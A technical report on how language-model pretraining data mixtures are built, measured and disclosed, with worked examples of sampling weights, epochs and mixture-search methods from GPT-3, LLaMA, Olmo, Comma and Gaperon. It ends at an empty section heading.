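# Documenting and reproducing the data mixtures used to pretrain language models

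## What a pretraining data mixture is

A pretraining data mixture is the set of text sources used to pretrain a language model, along with the proportion of the training text that comes from each. Web pages usually make up most of it, and the rest is code, scientific papers, books and encyclopedias. Two developers can start from similar public material and still train on quite different text, because each decides what to remove and how often to repeat what remains. Some developers publish these decisions in full, including the training files, but many publish only a few sentences about them.

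### Tokens and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings, sometimes whole words and often pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, gives the size of its text in both words and tokens. Its 1,928 billion words of web text came to 2,479 billion tokens, or about 1.3 tokens per word, while its code came to about 1.6 tokens per word. A different tokenizer would give different token counts.

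Training consists of one exercise, repeated trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program looks up which token really came next and adjusts the model's parameters so that this token becomes a little more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

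$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[-\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. A token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The formula counts every token the same, whatever its source, so a source shapes the model through the number of its tokens that appear in training. This is why the proportions matter.

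Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen more carefully, and then taught the model to follow instructions and reason at length. The early stages, which produce the base model, took more than 90% of their computing. Later stages refine particular skills, but a model's general command of language comes mainly from pretraining, according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), an account of how to prepare web text for training.

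### From the crawl to the training run

Most mixtures begin with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Its software follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches, and anyone may download the archive for free. Common Crawl reports that its archive exceeds 10 pebibytes (a pebibyte is about a million gigabytes) and that 64% of large language models were trained on its data.

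Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and each dated release is a snapshot. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. Snapshots overlap heavily, so a developer who combines many of them collects many pages several times. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from August 7 to 20 and captured 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

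Developers also choose different snapshots. Soldaini and colleagues used 25 of the 97 that existed in early 2024. Ettinger and colleagues used 104, ending in December 2024, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on English and Chinese web text, draws on crawls up to October 2025. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audit what developers disclose about 41 model releases. They point out that the name "Common Crawl" does not specify which material a developer selected or how the developer transformed it. Developers apply these transformations in a fairly standard order.

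The first step is text extraction. The archive stores pages as HTML, the markup that browsers read, in which an article sits among menus, scripts and footers. An extraction program tries to keep only the article. Common Crawl also offers text that it has already extracted, and many early collections used it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that the choice of extractor noticeably changed the resulting model. They extracted text from the same crawl data in three ways, applied the same filters to each output, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters with a fixed recipe. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7 across 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers. The models trained on text from two stricter extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

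Filtering removes most of what extraction yields. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of 84.6%. Curators have to choose a threshold for such classifiers. Soldaini and colleagues kept pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which alone removed 61.7% of their data by size.

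Quality filters are more contentious. Some are hand-written rules, such as deleting paragraphs without final punctuation. Others are small classifiers that score each page by its resemblance to examples of good text. Li and colleagues compared several and got the best result from a simple classifier whose positive examples were instruction-following data and plain-language explanations from a question-and-answer forum. That classifier raised their score from 27.5 to 30.2. Soldaini and colleagues object to the word "quality" because the criteria reflect somebody's view of which writing deserves to stay.

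Deduplication then removes repeated text. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three passes:

- Exact copies went first, which took the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
- Near-copies went next, such as one article on two sites with different headers. The usual technique, MinHash, gives each document a short fingerprint, so that a program can find likely matches without comparing every pair in full. This left 9.8 billion documents.
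- The last pass deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside the surviving documents while keeping at least one copy of each. It removed 14% of the remaining text.

They ended with 9.7 billion documents, about one in twenty-six of those they started with. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French models, the developers chose an English web collection that had also shrunk greatly, losing 80% of its data when near-copies were removed across 99 snapshots. Without this step, a model would see some boilerplate thousands of times, and Li and colleagues note that repetition encourages a model to memorize text.

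The tokenizer then converts the surviving text into numbers. Developers also choose different vocabularies for their tokenizers. OpenEuroLLM, a European research consortium, built a 256,000-entry vocabulary to suit European languages for its first model, according to its *Prelude 9B* announcement.

The last step is weighted sampling, in which the mixture takes effect. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in detail. Before each document, a random number generator picks a source (web, code, mathematics and so on), with a probability that depends on that source's sampling weight. The program takes the next document from a shuffled list for that source, adds it to a long string of tokens with a separator after it, and cuts the string into windows of 4,097 tokens for training. When a source runs out, the program reshuffles it and starts again, so a small source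 with a high weight is repeated several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. A weight means little unless its unit, such as documents or tokens, is known, since one document may hold a hundred tokens and another a hundred thousand.

### A mixture with three main ingredients

Ettinger and colleagues published the size of each source after cleaning and the number of tokens used from it in training. The table has separate rows for web pages, code and encyclopedic text (Wikipedia and Wikibooks), and one row for the remaining sources, mostly scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The last column shows the number of tokens used in training divided by the number available.

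| Source | Tokens available | Share of all available text | Tokens used in training | Share of the mixture | Used ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Encyclopedic text | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |
| Everything else | 1.03 trillion | 11.0% | 1.01 trillion | 17.0% | 0.98 |

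The third column shows the natural distribution, the mixture that results if training draws on every source in proportion to its size. The developers departed from it most for code. They trained on their code three times on average but used only about half of their web tokens. Encyclopedic text kept its tiny share, which may surprise readers who expect Wikipedia to make up much of the mixture and shows that a source's reputation is not a reliable guide to its share.

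*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a rougher mixture as typical, with 80% web, 10% code, 5% books and papers, and 5% curated text. Developers can also divide a mixture by language or topic as well as by source. OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude 9B's mixture as roughly 80% English and 20% other languages, and Ettinger and colleagues set separate proportions for 24 topics within their web text.

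A source's share of the natural distribution reflects how much of it people have put online and how easily a crawler can reach it, which has little to do with how much a model gains from it. Code, for example, would be one token in seventy, too little for a model that has to write programs. Ettinger and colleagues looked for better proportions by training many proxy models, which are small enough to train by the dozen, each on a different mixture. They fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the proportions, then searched for the best mixture that would not repeat any source more than about four to seven times. They capped repeats because each further repeat of the same text teaches a model less.

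They checked one part of the result, the balance of topics within web text, on models with one billion parameters. The new balance beat the natural one on average but did slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks, so its benefit depends on which tasks the developer cares about.

Giving more weight to reputable sources does not guarantee an improvement either. Li and colleagues compared four public datasets and found that the best one, RefinedWeb, contained only filtered web pages. It scored 36.9, against 35.3 and 35.0 for two datasets that added curated sources such as Wikipedia. Those two also used Common Crawl's weaker text extraction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing.

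### Three levels of release

How much an outsider can learn about a mixture depends first on how the developer releases the model.

When a model is available only through an interface, as with Claude, GPT and Gemini, users send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They can't see the parameters or the training data, and they know only what the company chooses to write about the mixture.

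An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Recent examples are Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, all from Chinese developers. The download does not include the training data, and descriptions of that data range from fairly detailed to almost nonexistent. People often call such models "open source", which overstates what they offer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of the term.

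A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and either its training data or enough information to rebuild that data. Pythia, Olmo, Apertus and Marin are fully open, as is Prelude 9B, which OpenEuroLLM trained on about 10 trillion tokens and released with its data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

Open-weight and fully open models are not sharply divided. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, treats openness as a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as the main example of a model family in between, since Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all of it. Islam and Zaman still found a wide gap between the two groups when they scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met about 5 on average and the 14 fully open ones about 16, and the lowest fully open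 score was above the highest open-weight one. Part of that gap follows from how they defined the groups, because publishing data and code helped qualify a release as fully open and also earned it points. None of the open-weight entries and only 3 of the 14 fully open ones met the criterion for describing the data by subject area, so readers may have to work out the proportions themselves even when a developer releases all its data.

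### Why outsiders want to know

- If test questions leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect recall more than ability, and none of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited documented this overlap fully enough to meet their criterion.
- Models can repeat passages that they memorized in training, including copyrighted text and personal information about people who never agreed to appear there.
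- The choice of sources and filters skews a model toward some languages and viewpoints, and audits of web corpora have found filters that discard text associated with minority identities at a higher rate than other text.
- Authors and publishers want to know whether developers used their work, and some have sent legal opt-out requests to Common Crawl, which publishes the list.
- Researchers who want to explain a model's behavior need to see what it learned from, and Ai2 credits its open releases with helping independent researchers to trace the origins of a model's reasoning and to find gaps in its medical knowledge.

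These groups need different information. A publisher may need only a list of websites, while a researcher who wants to train a comparable model needs the snapshots, the filters, the weights and the order of the steps. Their needs raise the questions of what a developer must disclose for others to reproduce the mixture, why some developers disclose it and others don't, and how much an outsider can reconstruct from a full description, a partial one or only the finished model.

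## What a sampling weight measures

Most published mixtures list each source with a percentage, usually its sampling weight. Two developers can both publish "papers, 10%" but train on very different amounts of scientific text because one counts documents and the other counts tokens. Developers don't always say which unit they used, but readers can often work it out from the other published figures.

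### Definition and units

At each random draw, the program picks source $i$ with probability $w_i$, and all the weights add up to 1. The unit of the weight is whatever the program takes in one draw, such as a whole document or a sequence, which is a fixed-length run of tokens that the model processes as one example. OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*, a guide to Ai2's training software, covers tools for mixing by token, by document and by sequence.

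If the weight counts tokens, it is also the token share, and two formulas give everything else:

$$D_i = w_i\,T \qquad\qquad E_i = \frac{D_i}{U_i}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of tokens in the training run, $D_i$ is the number drawn from source $i$, $U_i$ is the number of unique tokens in that source, and $E_i$ is the number of epochs. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of Meta models trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, with 2.5% of them drawn from the scientific archive arXiv at 1.06 epochs. A run of 1.4 trillion tokens therefore drew 35 billion from arXiv, which must have held about 33 billion unique tokens.

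If the weight counts documents, the length of the documents comes in. A source that supplies a fraction $p_i$ of the documents, with an average length of $\ell_i$ tokens, has the token share

$$s_i = \frac{p_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j p_j\,\ell_j}$$

Suppose web pages average 500 tokens and papers 8,000, and the program draws 90% web pages and 10% papers. Each draw then adds an average of 450 tokens of web text and 800 tokens of papers, so papers make up 64% of the training tokens. A developer who wanted papers to supply 10% of the tokens would have to draw a paper only about once in every 145 documents. Programs that pick a source before each document, such as the one behind OPEN-1B, need this correction when the intended proportions are in tokens.

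Sampling weights are easier to interpret when they apply to sequences. In *Gaperon*, the program draws each training sequence from one source according to the weights. All sequences have the same length, so a source that supplies 5% of the sequences also supplies 5% of the tokens.

Byte shares differ from token shares because a tokenizer cuts some kinds of text into smaller pieces than others. Multiplying each source's bytes by its average number of tokens per byte, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the token shares. Word shares need the same correction, using tokens per word. In the Dolma collection, for example, code took more tokens per word than web text did.

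Tables of sampling weights often also list each source's size on disk and number of epochs, which are different quantities. Size on disk measures how much data the developer collected, whether or not training used it. The number of epochs depends on the weight, the size of the source and the length of the run, so training can pass through a small source six times even if its weight is tiny.

### GPT-3 and LLaMA

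OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources, with the token count and sampling weight of each. The last column below shows the results of the formulas above for the training run's 300 billion tokens.

| GPT-3 source | Tokens available | Weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 |
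| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 |

OpenAI defined the weight as the fraction of training examples that came from each source. Every example was 2,048 tokens long, with short documents joined to fill it, so the weights are also token shares. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.) OpenAI did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. Common Crawl held 82% of the available tokens and supplied 60% of the training text, while WebText2 held 4% and supplied 22%. The epochs column shows that training used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, so the 410 billion tokens available from that source are more than twice the number used in training.

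Touvron and colleagues published the weight, the epochs and the size on disk of seven sources. The last three columns below follow from theirs.

| LLaMA source | Weight | Epochs | Size on disk | Tokens drawn | Unique tokens | Bytes per unique token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67.0% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB | 938 billion | 853 billion | 3.9 |
| C4 (also web pages) | 15.0% | 1.06 | 783 GB | 210 billion | 198 billion | 4.0 |
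| GitHub code | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB | 63 billion | 98 billion | 3.3 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB | 63 billion | 26 billion | 3.2 |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB | 63 billion | 28 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB | 35 billion | 33 billion | 2.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 1.03 | 78 GB | 28 billion | 27 billion | 2.9 |

The original table calls the weight a "sampling proportion" without giving a unit, but the other columns indicate that it counts tokens. On that reading, every source has between 2.8 and 4.0 bytes per token, which is plausible for English text, code and formulas. If the weights counted documents, 4.5% of the sampled documents would be books. One book is as long as a hundred or more web pages, so this would have taken far more text than two passes through the 85 gigabytes of books could provide.

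Code, Wikipedia and books each have a weight of 4.5%, so the model trained on 63 billion tokens of each. That amounts to almost two and a half passes through Wikipedia but less than two-thirds of the code. The same weight can therefore mean that one source is repeated and another is only partly used.

The unique tokens add up to about 1.26 trillion. Touvron and colleagues describe their dataset as containing roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, which is closer to the number drawn during training. The two counts are close because LLaMA repeated little of its data. In a mixture with heavy repetition, the stated size could differ severalfold depending on whether it counts unique tokens or tokens drawn.

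The epochs column also applies only to the two larger models, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two smaller ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with the same sampling weights. Dividing the column by 1.4 gives their epochs, which are about 0.79 for Common Crawl, 0.46 for code and 1.75 for Wikipedia. The smaller models therefore did not complete a full pass through Common Crawl, although the largest model did with the same mixture.

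### Comma and the repeats column

A developer can also start from the repeats and let the weights follow. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected openly licensed text from 30 sources and used it to train two models called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. For each source they decided how many times training should pass through it, mostly on the strength of small test models. If $S_i$ is the size of a source in gigabytes and $r_i$ its number of repeats, its share of the mixture is

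$$w_i = \frac{r_i\,S_i}{\sum_j r_j\,S_j}$$

These are the eight largest sources after filtering. The third column is the natural distribution, measured in bytes.

| Comma source | Size | Share of available bytes | Repeats | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 661.1 GB | 36.0% | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Code | 259.9 GB | 14.1% | 2 | 13.0% |
| Scientific papers (peS2o) | 182.6 GB | 9.9% | 6 | 27.4% |
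| Medical papers (PubMed) | 147.1 GB | 8.0% | 1 | 3.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 89.7 GB | 4.9% | 6 | 13.5% |
| US court decisions (Caselaw Access Project) | 77.5 GB | 4.2% | 1 | 1.9% |
| Web pages with open licences | 58.1 GB | 3.2% | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikimedia sites | 57.4 GB | 3.1% | 6 | 8.6% |
| The other 22 sources | 304.9 GB | 16.6% | 0.25 to 6 | 19.0% |

This format shows the developers' judgement of each source more clearly than LLaMA's does. They used only a quarter of the patents and repeated the peS2o papers six times. They used all of the code twice, but its share stayed close to its natural one because the average gigabyte in the collection was used about 2.2 times. A source gets more than its natural share only when its repeat count is above the average for the run.

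Kandpal and colleagues also give a token count for each source. In every row, the count is the number of gigabytes drawn divided by four, to within rounding. The counts are therefore estimates that assume four bytes per token for every source, and the percentages are shares of bytes. LLaMA's figures imply 3.3 bytes per token for code. At that rate, Comma's 520 gigabytes of code would come to about 156 billion tokens, where the table has 130 billion. The true figure may differ from both, since Comma's developers trained their own tokenizer on their own data. Someone who rebuilt the mixture from the token column would still get the order of the sources right, but would probably have somewhat too little code.

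### Weights as set and shares as seen

A sampling weight is a setting, while a source's token share is the fraction of the training tokens that came from it. Lac and Wu (2026) are unusually open about the difference in *NeoMME*. They trained two small models that take both text and images as input, on a planned 524 billion tokens or so. Text-only data makes up 55% of the tokens and data with images the other 45%, and each of these streams has its own weights that add up to 1. FineWeb-Edu, a set of English web pages selected for educational value, has a weight of 0.168 within the text stream, so it makes up 9.2% of the whole run. Reading that weight as a share of the whole run would nearly double the figure.

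Lac and Wu also list "expected tokens" for each source, such as 48.3 billion for FineWeb-Edu. They calculate these by multiplying the source's weight by the size of the stream, which is correct only if the weight is a token share. They warn in their appendix that it may not be, because the weights of the text sources apply before document packing and are "not observed shares of tokens, documents, or examples".

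Packing joins documents end to end to fill long sequences, here of 16,384 tokens. If the program draws whole documents before it packs them, long documents take up more of the sequence than short ones. The text stream contains both long and short documents, with text from PDF files at a weight of 0.131 and several sets of exam-style questions at weights below 0.001. If an average PDF had 5,000 tokens and an average question had 50, two such sources with equal weights would differ a hundredfold in tokens. The expected tokens are best read as a plan, and finding the real shares would require counting tokens by source during the run.

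Random variation in sampling has little effect on a source's share of the data at this scale. The last 100 billion tokens of Gaperon's training amount to about 24 million sequences of 4,096 tokens. A source with a weight of 0.3% should supply about 73,000 of them, and chance would typically change that number by about 270, or 0.4%.

Sources that run out are a bigger problem. In OLMo-core, the user can set a target ratio for each source, which the guide defines as a share of all tokens, and a limit on repetition. In one of the guide's examples, a run of a billion tokens takes 30% from one source, with a repetition limit of 1.5. The source must therefore hold at least 200 million tokens to supply the 300 million needed. If a source is too small and the user has not allowed repetition, the program stops with an error. OPEN-1B's program instead reshuffles an exhausted source and continues, so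 weights that would stop a run in OLMo-core can lead to many extra epochs.

Documents within a source can also have their own weights. The English web text in *Gaperon* came from a collection without near-duplicates, but the developers restored some of the repetition by showing the model a page more often if the web had held more copies of it. These document weights do not appear in the table of sources. They also make "epoch" ambiguous, because one pass through such a source shows some pages several times.

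The first version of this step had a bug that wrote the copies of a page one after another in the training files. The developers noticed only when the model's prediction error was suspiciously low. Fixing the bug did not change the sampling weights.

Even a correct token share can overstate a source's part in training, because some tokens serve only as context. NeoMME, for example, is trained to fill in hidden words, and its image patches count as input tokens even though it never predicts them. OLMo-core lets users exclude chosen tokens from the training objective. For an ordinary language model that predicts every token, as in the formula at the start of this report, the token share is the right measure.

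### Weights that change during training

Everything so far assumes fixed weights, but many developers change them partway through a run, often to put the material they value most at the end. *Gaperon*'s developers used up to six mixtures in succession, switching when the model's test scores stopped improving. The table shows five sources used to train their 8-billion-parameter model, with the average over the whole run in the last column. FLAN is a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

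| Phase | Naive | Drop-in-the-ocean | High-Quality | White Pepper | Black Pepper | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the phase | 1,800 billion | 1,200 billion | 500 billion | 400 billion | 100 billion | 4,000 billion |
| Educational web pages, English | 29.5% | 28.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| French web, top tier | 16.7% | 25.8% | 22.6% | 24.1% | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| French web, second tier | 12.1% | 8.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1% |
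| Synthetic textbooks | 0 | 0 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| FLAN | 0 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 15.9% | 1.6% |

To get the last column, weight each phase by its length:

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{\sum_k T_k\,w_{i,k}}{\sum_k T_k}$$

where $T_k$ is the number of tokens in phase $k$ and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of source $i$ in that phase. For FLAN the phases contribute 0, 18.0, 16.5, 12.0 and 15.9 billion tokens, or about 62 billion out of 4 trillion.

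Either column alone would mislead someone trying to repeat the run. Given only the final phase, they might use 15.9% FLAN throughout, which is ten times too much. Given only the average, they would spread FLAN evenly across training, although a quarter of it came in the last fortieth. The average also makes small late additions easy to miss. The White Pepper phase introduced the training questions of popular benchmarks, at about 0.7% of its tokens. These questions make up 0.1% of the whole run, which many tables would round to zero, although anyone judging the model's test scores would want to know about them.

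One table also doesn't cover every model from the run. The developers released a version called Young after 3.5 trillion tokens, before either Pepper phase, and one called Pepper after all 4 trillion. FLAN makes up about 1.0% of Young's training tokens and 1.6% of Pepper's. The developers trained the largest Gaperon model, with 24 billion parameters, on only 2 trillion tokens and skipped the White Pepper phase, so its FLAN share is 2.3%.

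Comma's sampling weights also changed during training. Kandpal and colleagues ended each run with a "cool-down", a short final phase on selected sources. In the smaller run, it lasted 37.7 billion tokens and raised open-access books from 1.8% of the mixture to 16%. The main table lists at most six passes over any source, but the cool-down added two more for several small sources. The 2-trillion-token run doubled both phases, so some sources were used up to 16 times.

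The cool-down has its own table, and one row is inconsistent. For LibreTexts, a catalogue of open textbooks, two passes through 3.6 gigabytes give 1.8 billion tokens, which would be almost 5% of the phase, but the table lists 0.48%. The percentages add up to 100 only with 0.48%, while the 3.6 gigabytes matches the size in the main table. A reader can't tell from the table alone which amount the model saw.

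A table of phases still leaves out the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Kandpal and colleagues lowered it steadily to zero during the cool-down, so a token near the end changed Comma less than the same token would have at the start of that phase. *Gaperon*'s developers cut it to a third partway through the High-Quality phase of the 8-billion-parameter run, without changing the sampling weights. Two stretches of training with identical mixtures can therefore affect the model by different amounts.

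## How much the weights matter and whether they can be copied

A published table of weights is useful to other developers only if changing the weights noticeably changes the model and weights that work well on one team's data also work well on another's. There is fairly good experimental evidence that weights affect model quality, but they carry over to other data only under narrow conditions. Developers copy them anyway. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *AutoScale* that some reuse weights designed for earlier models. Ai2's announcement of *Olmix* (2026), a tool for choosing weights, lists copying from earlier work as a common habit, along with expensive sweeps and manual adjustment.

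### How developers search for weights

The direct way to compare mixtures is to train the full model on each one and test it. This is too expensive for large models, so developers use proxy models.

DoReMi (2023) needed only one or two proxies. It adjusted the weights while a proxy was training, giving more weight to sources that the proxy predicted badly. *BiMix* (2024) lists the weights it produced for the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. The share of pages linked from Reddit rose from 12.4% to 19.1%, and the share of arXiv papers fell from 8.9% to 5.4%. RegMix (2024) trained hundreds of proxies on random mixtures and used the results to predict how untried mixtures would perform. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a simple formula for such predictions.

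Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, the paper behind Ai2's tool, compared the options at each stage of the search that set Olmo 3's weights. They recommend this procedure:

1. Generate random sets of weights, scattered around the natural distribution. For $m$ sources, use at least $3(m+1)$ sets, which is 75 sets for 24 sources.
2. Train one proxy model on each set and test it on every task. Their proxies had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each.
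3. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the weights.
4. Find the weights with the best predicted average score that do not repeat any source too often.

They score a model in bits per byte, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, adjusted for the answer's length. Their formula for task $i$ is

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}\,p_j\Bigr)$$

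where $p_j$ is the weight of source $j$, $c_i$ is the part of the score that no mixture can remove, and $a_{ij}$ is the effect of source $j$ on the task. Suppose a programming task has $c = 0.4$, a coefficient of −3 for code and 0 for everything else. The predicted score is 1.40 with no code, 1.14 with 10% code and 0.95 with 20%, so the second tenth helps less than the first. Ye and colleagues arrived at the exponential shape by training small models on five mixtures of code and web text.

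The method works only if proxies rank mixtures in the same order as larger models do. Chen and colleagues trained proxies and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, was above 0.89 for proxies with at least 15 million parameters and 0.73 for proxies with one million. The RegMix paper recommended proxies with one million parameters, but its public code built a model closer to 15 million, so anyone who followed the paper without checking the code would have used a much less reliable proxy.

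The predictions are also noisy. The weights with the best predicted score did not produce the best billion-parameter model, and weights moved slightly back towards the natural distribution did better.

### What better weights are worth

Chen and colleagues ran their configuration tests on 24 topics of web text and 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. To imitate the way a real dataset changes during development, they then added code in 15 programming languages and six scientific, mathematical and encyclopedic sources to the same 24 topics. Next they revised one of the six sources (a set of scientific PDFs), removed another, and split the revised PDFs by topic. This left 64 domains, their word for groups of data that each have their own weight. The table compares ways of updating the weights after each change. The improvement is the gain in bits per byte over the natural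 distribution, for models of one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Way of updating the weights | Proxy runs in total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Search all weights again after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Keep most earlier ratios, search again where sources interact | 272 | 12.0% |
| Keep all ratios among unchanged sources | 216 | 11.6% |

With a budget similar to that of the two methods that need less compute, a full search gained only 10.8%. In the best run with partial reuse, the model matched the natural distribution's final score after about 20,000 training steps instead of 61,000, which makes the mixture 3.05 times as data-efficient. Ai2's announcement attributes the 12.2% gain to the best mixture found by reuse, while the paper attributes it to a full search. The announcement may be quoting the best of three repetitions, but the gap is small either way.

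These are large gains for a change that adds no data, but the baseline is weak because few developers train on the natural distribution. A 12% gain in bits per byte also does not mean 12% more correct answers. Ye and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the default mixture of RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data that uses LLaMA's weights. Their optimized mixture reached the same loss (prediction error) as the default with 73% of the training steps. After 100 billion tokens, it matched what they estimate the default would reach with 48% more steps. LLaMA's weights were therefore some way from the best ones, even for data collected to resemble LLaMA's.

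Large changes in the weights can also make little difference. Kang and colleagues trained a model of 774 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, once with LLaMA's weights and once with equal weights for seven sources. Training was about equally efficient with both, although the two mixtures are very different. The average score on eight tasks was 0.459 with LLaMA's weights, 0.451 with equal weights and 0.475 with the weights they recommend.

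The best weights also depend on what the developer measures. Of the six mixtures Kang and colleagues compared, theirs had the lowest average perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) but the highest perplexity on code, at 7.5 against 5.8 for a mixture chosen with Ye and colleagues' formula. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) computes one set of weights to minimize the average loss over seven sources and another to minimize the loss on a set of instructions.

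### When ratios survive a change of data

The methods in the table that need less compute rely on what Chen and colleagues call mixture reuse, in which a team in effect copies its own earlier weights. Suppose three sources have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the team adds a fourth. The team treats the old three as one block and searches only for the split between the block and the new source. If the best split is 0.4 for the block and 0.6 for the new source, the final weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The old sources keep their ratios to one another, and the search is much smaller than one over all four weights.

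Reuse kept 95% of the gain from a full search, so ratios can outlive the dataset for which a team chose them. Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss from reuse, assuming their formula holds:

$$F(q_{\text{reuse}}) - F(q^*) \le C\,\kappa\,\lVert \tilde p - q^*_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

Here $F$ is the average score, $q_{\text{reuse}}$ is the mixture found by reuse, and $q^*$ is the best mixture. The last factor is the distance between the old ratios $\tilde p$ and the ratios that would now be best for the same sources. $\kappa$ measures how much the old and new sources affect the same tasks, and $C$ is a constant.

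Web pages about software development are an example of the case where $\kappa$ is large. When Ai2 added a dataset of code, the best weight for that web topic changed sharply, while the other main web topics kept roughly their old proportions. Searching again for that weight along with the code weights removed part of the loss. Ai2's weight for web pages about programming is therefore probably wrong for a developer with more or less code than Ai2, even if the web pages are exactly the same.

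### Copying weights onto different text

Another team usually has different web pages too, or has filtered them differently. Li and colleagues tested this case by applying LLaMA's proportions to four versions of Common Crawl text. They trained one set of one-billion-parameter models on web text alone and another with 33% of the web text replaced by Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. The scores use the same 0-to-100 scale as their other tests.

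| Web text | Alone | With LLaMA's proportions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web text | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| Li and colleagues' filtered text | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The gain shrinks as the web text improves, and with the best web text it turns into a loss. This makes sense if a source's weight reflects how much better it is than the text it replaces. Books and papers were better than an average page of C4, but not better than pages that passed a strict filter. Replacing the worst web text with the best added 7.4 points, more than three times the gain from the weights in any row. However, the test covers only small models and mostly general language tasks. When Li and colleagues trained a larger model that also had to handle mathematics and code, they added data for both.

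Ye and colleagues copied weights more carefully, adapting those DoReMi had produced for the Pile to RedPajama by matching sources that appear in both. They also ran DoReMi on RedPajama itself. Their own mixture gave a lower loss than either set of DoReMi weights. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists poor transfer between datasets, objectives, models and validation sets as an open problem for data mixing methods in general.

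Some published weights can't be copied exactly because the categories they apply to aren't clearly defined. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta chose these shares by training small models on candidate mixtures, much as described above. Someone with a different collection would have to decide which of their own documents count as "general knowledge" before applying the 50%.

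### Longer runs need different weights

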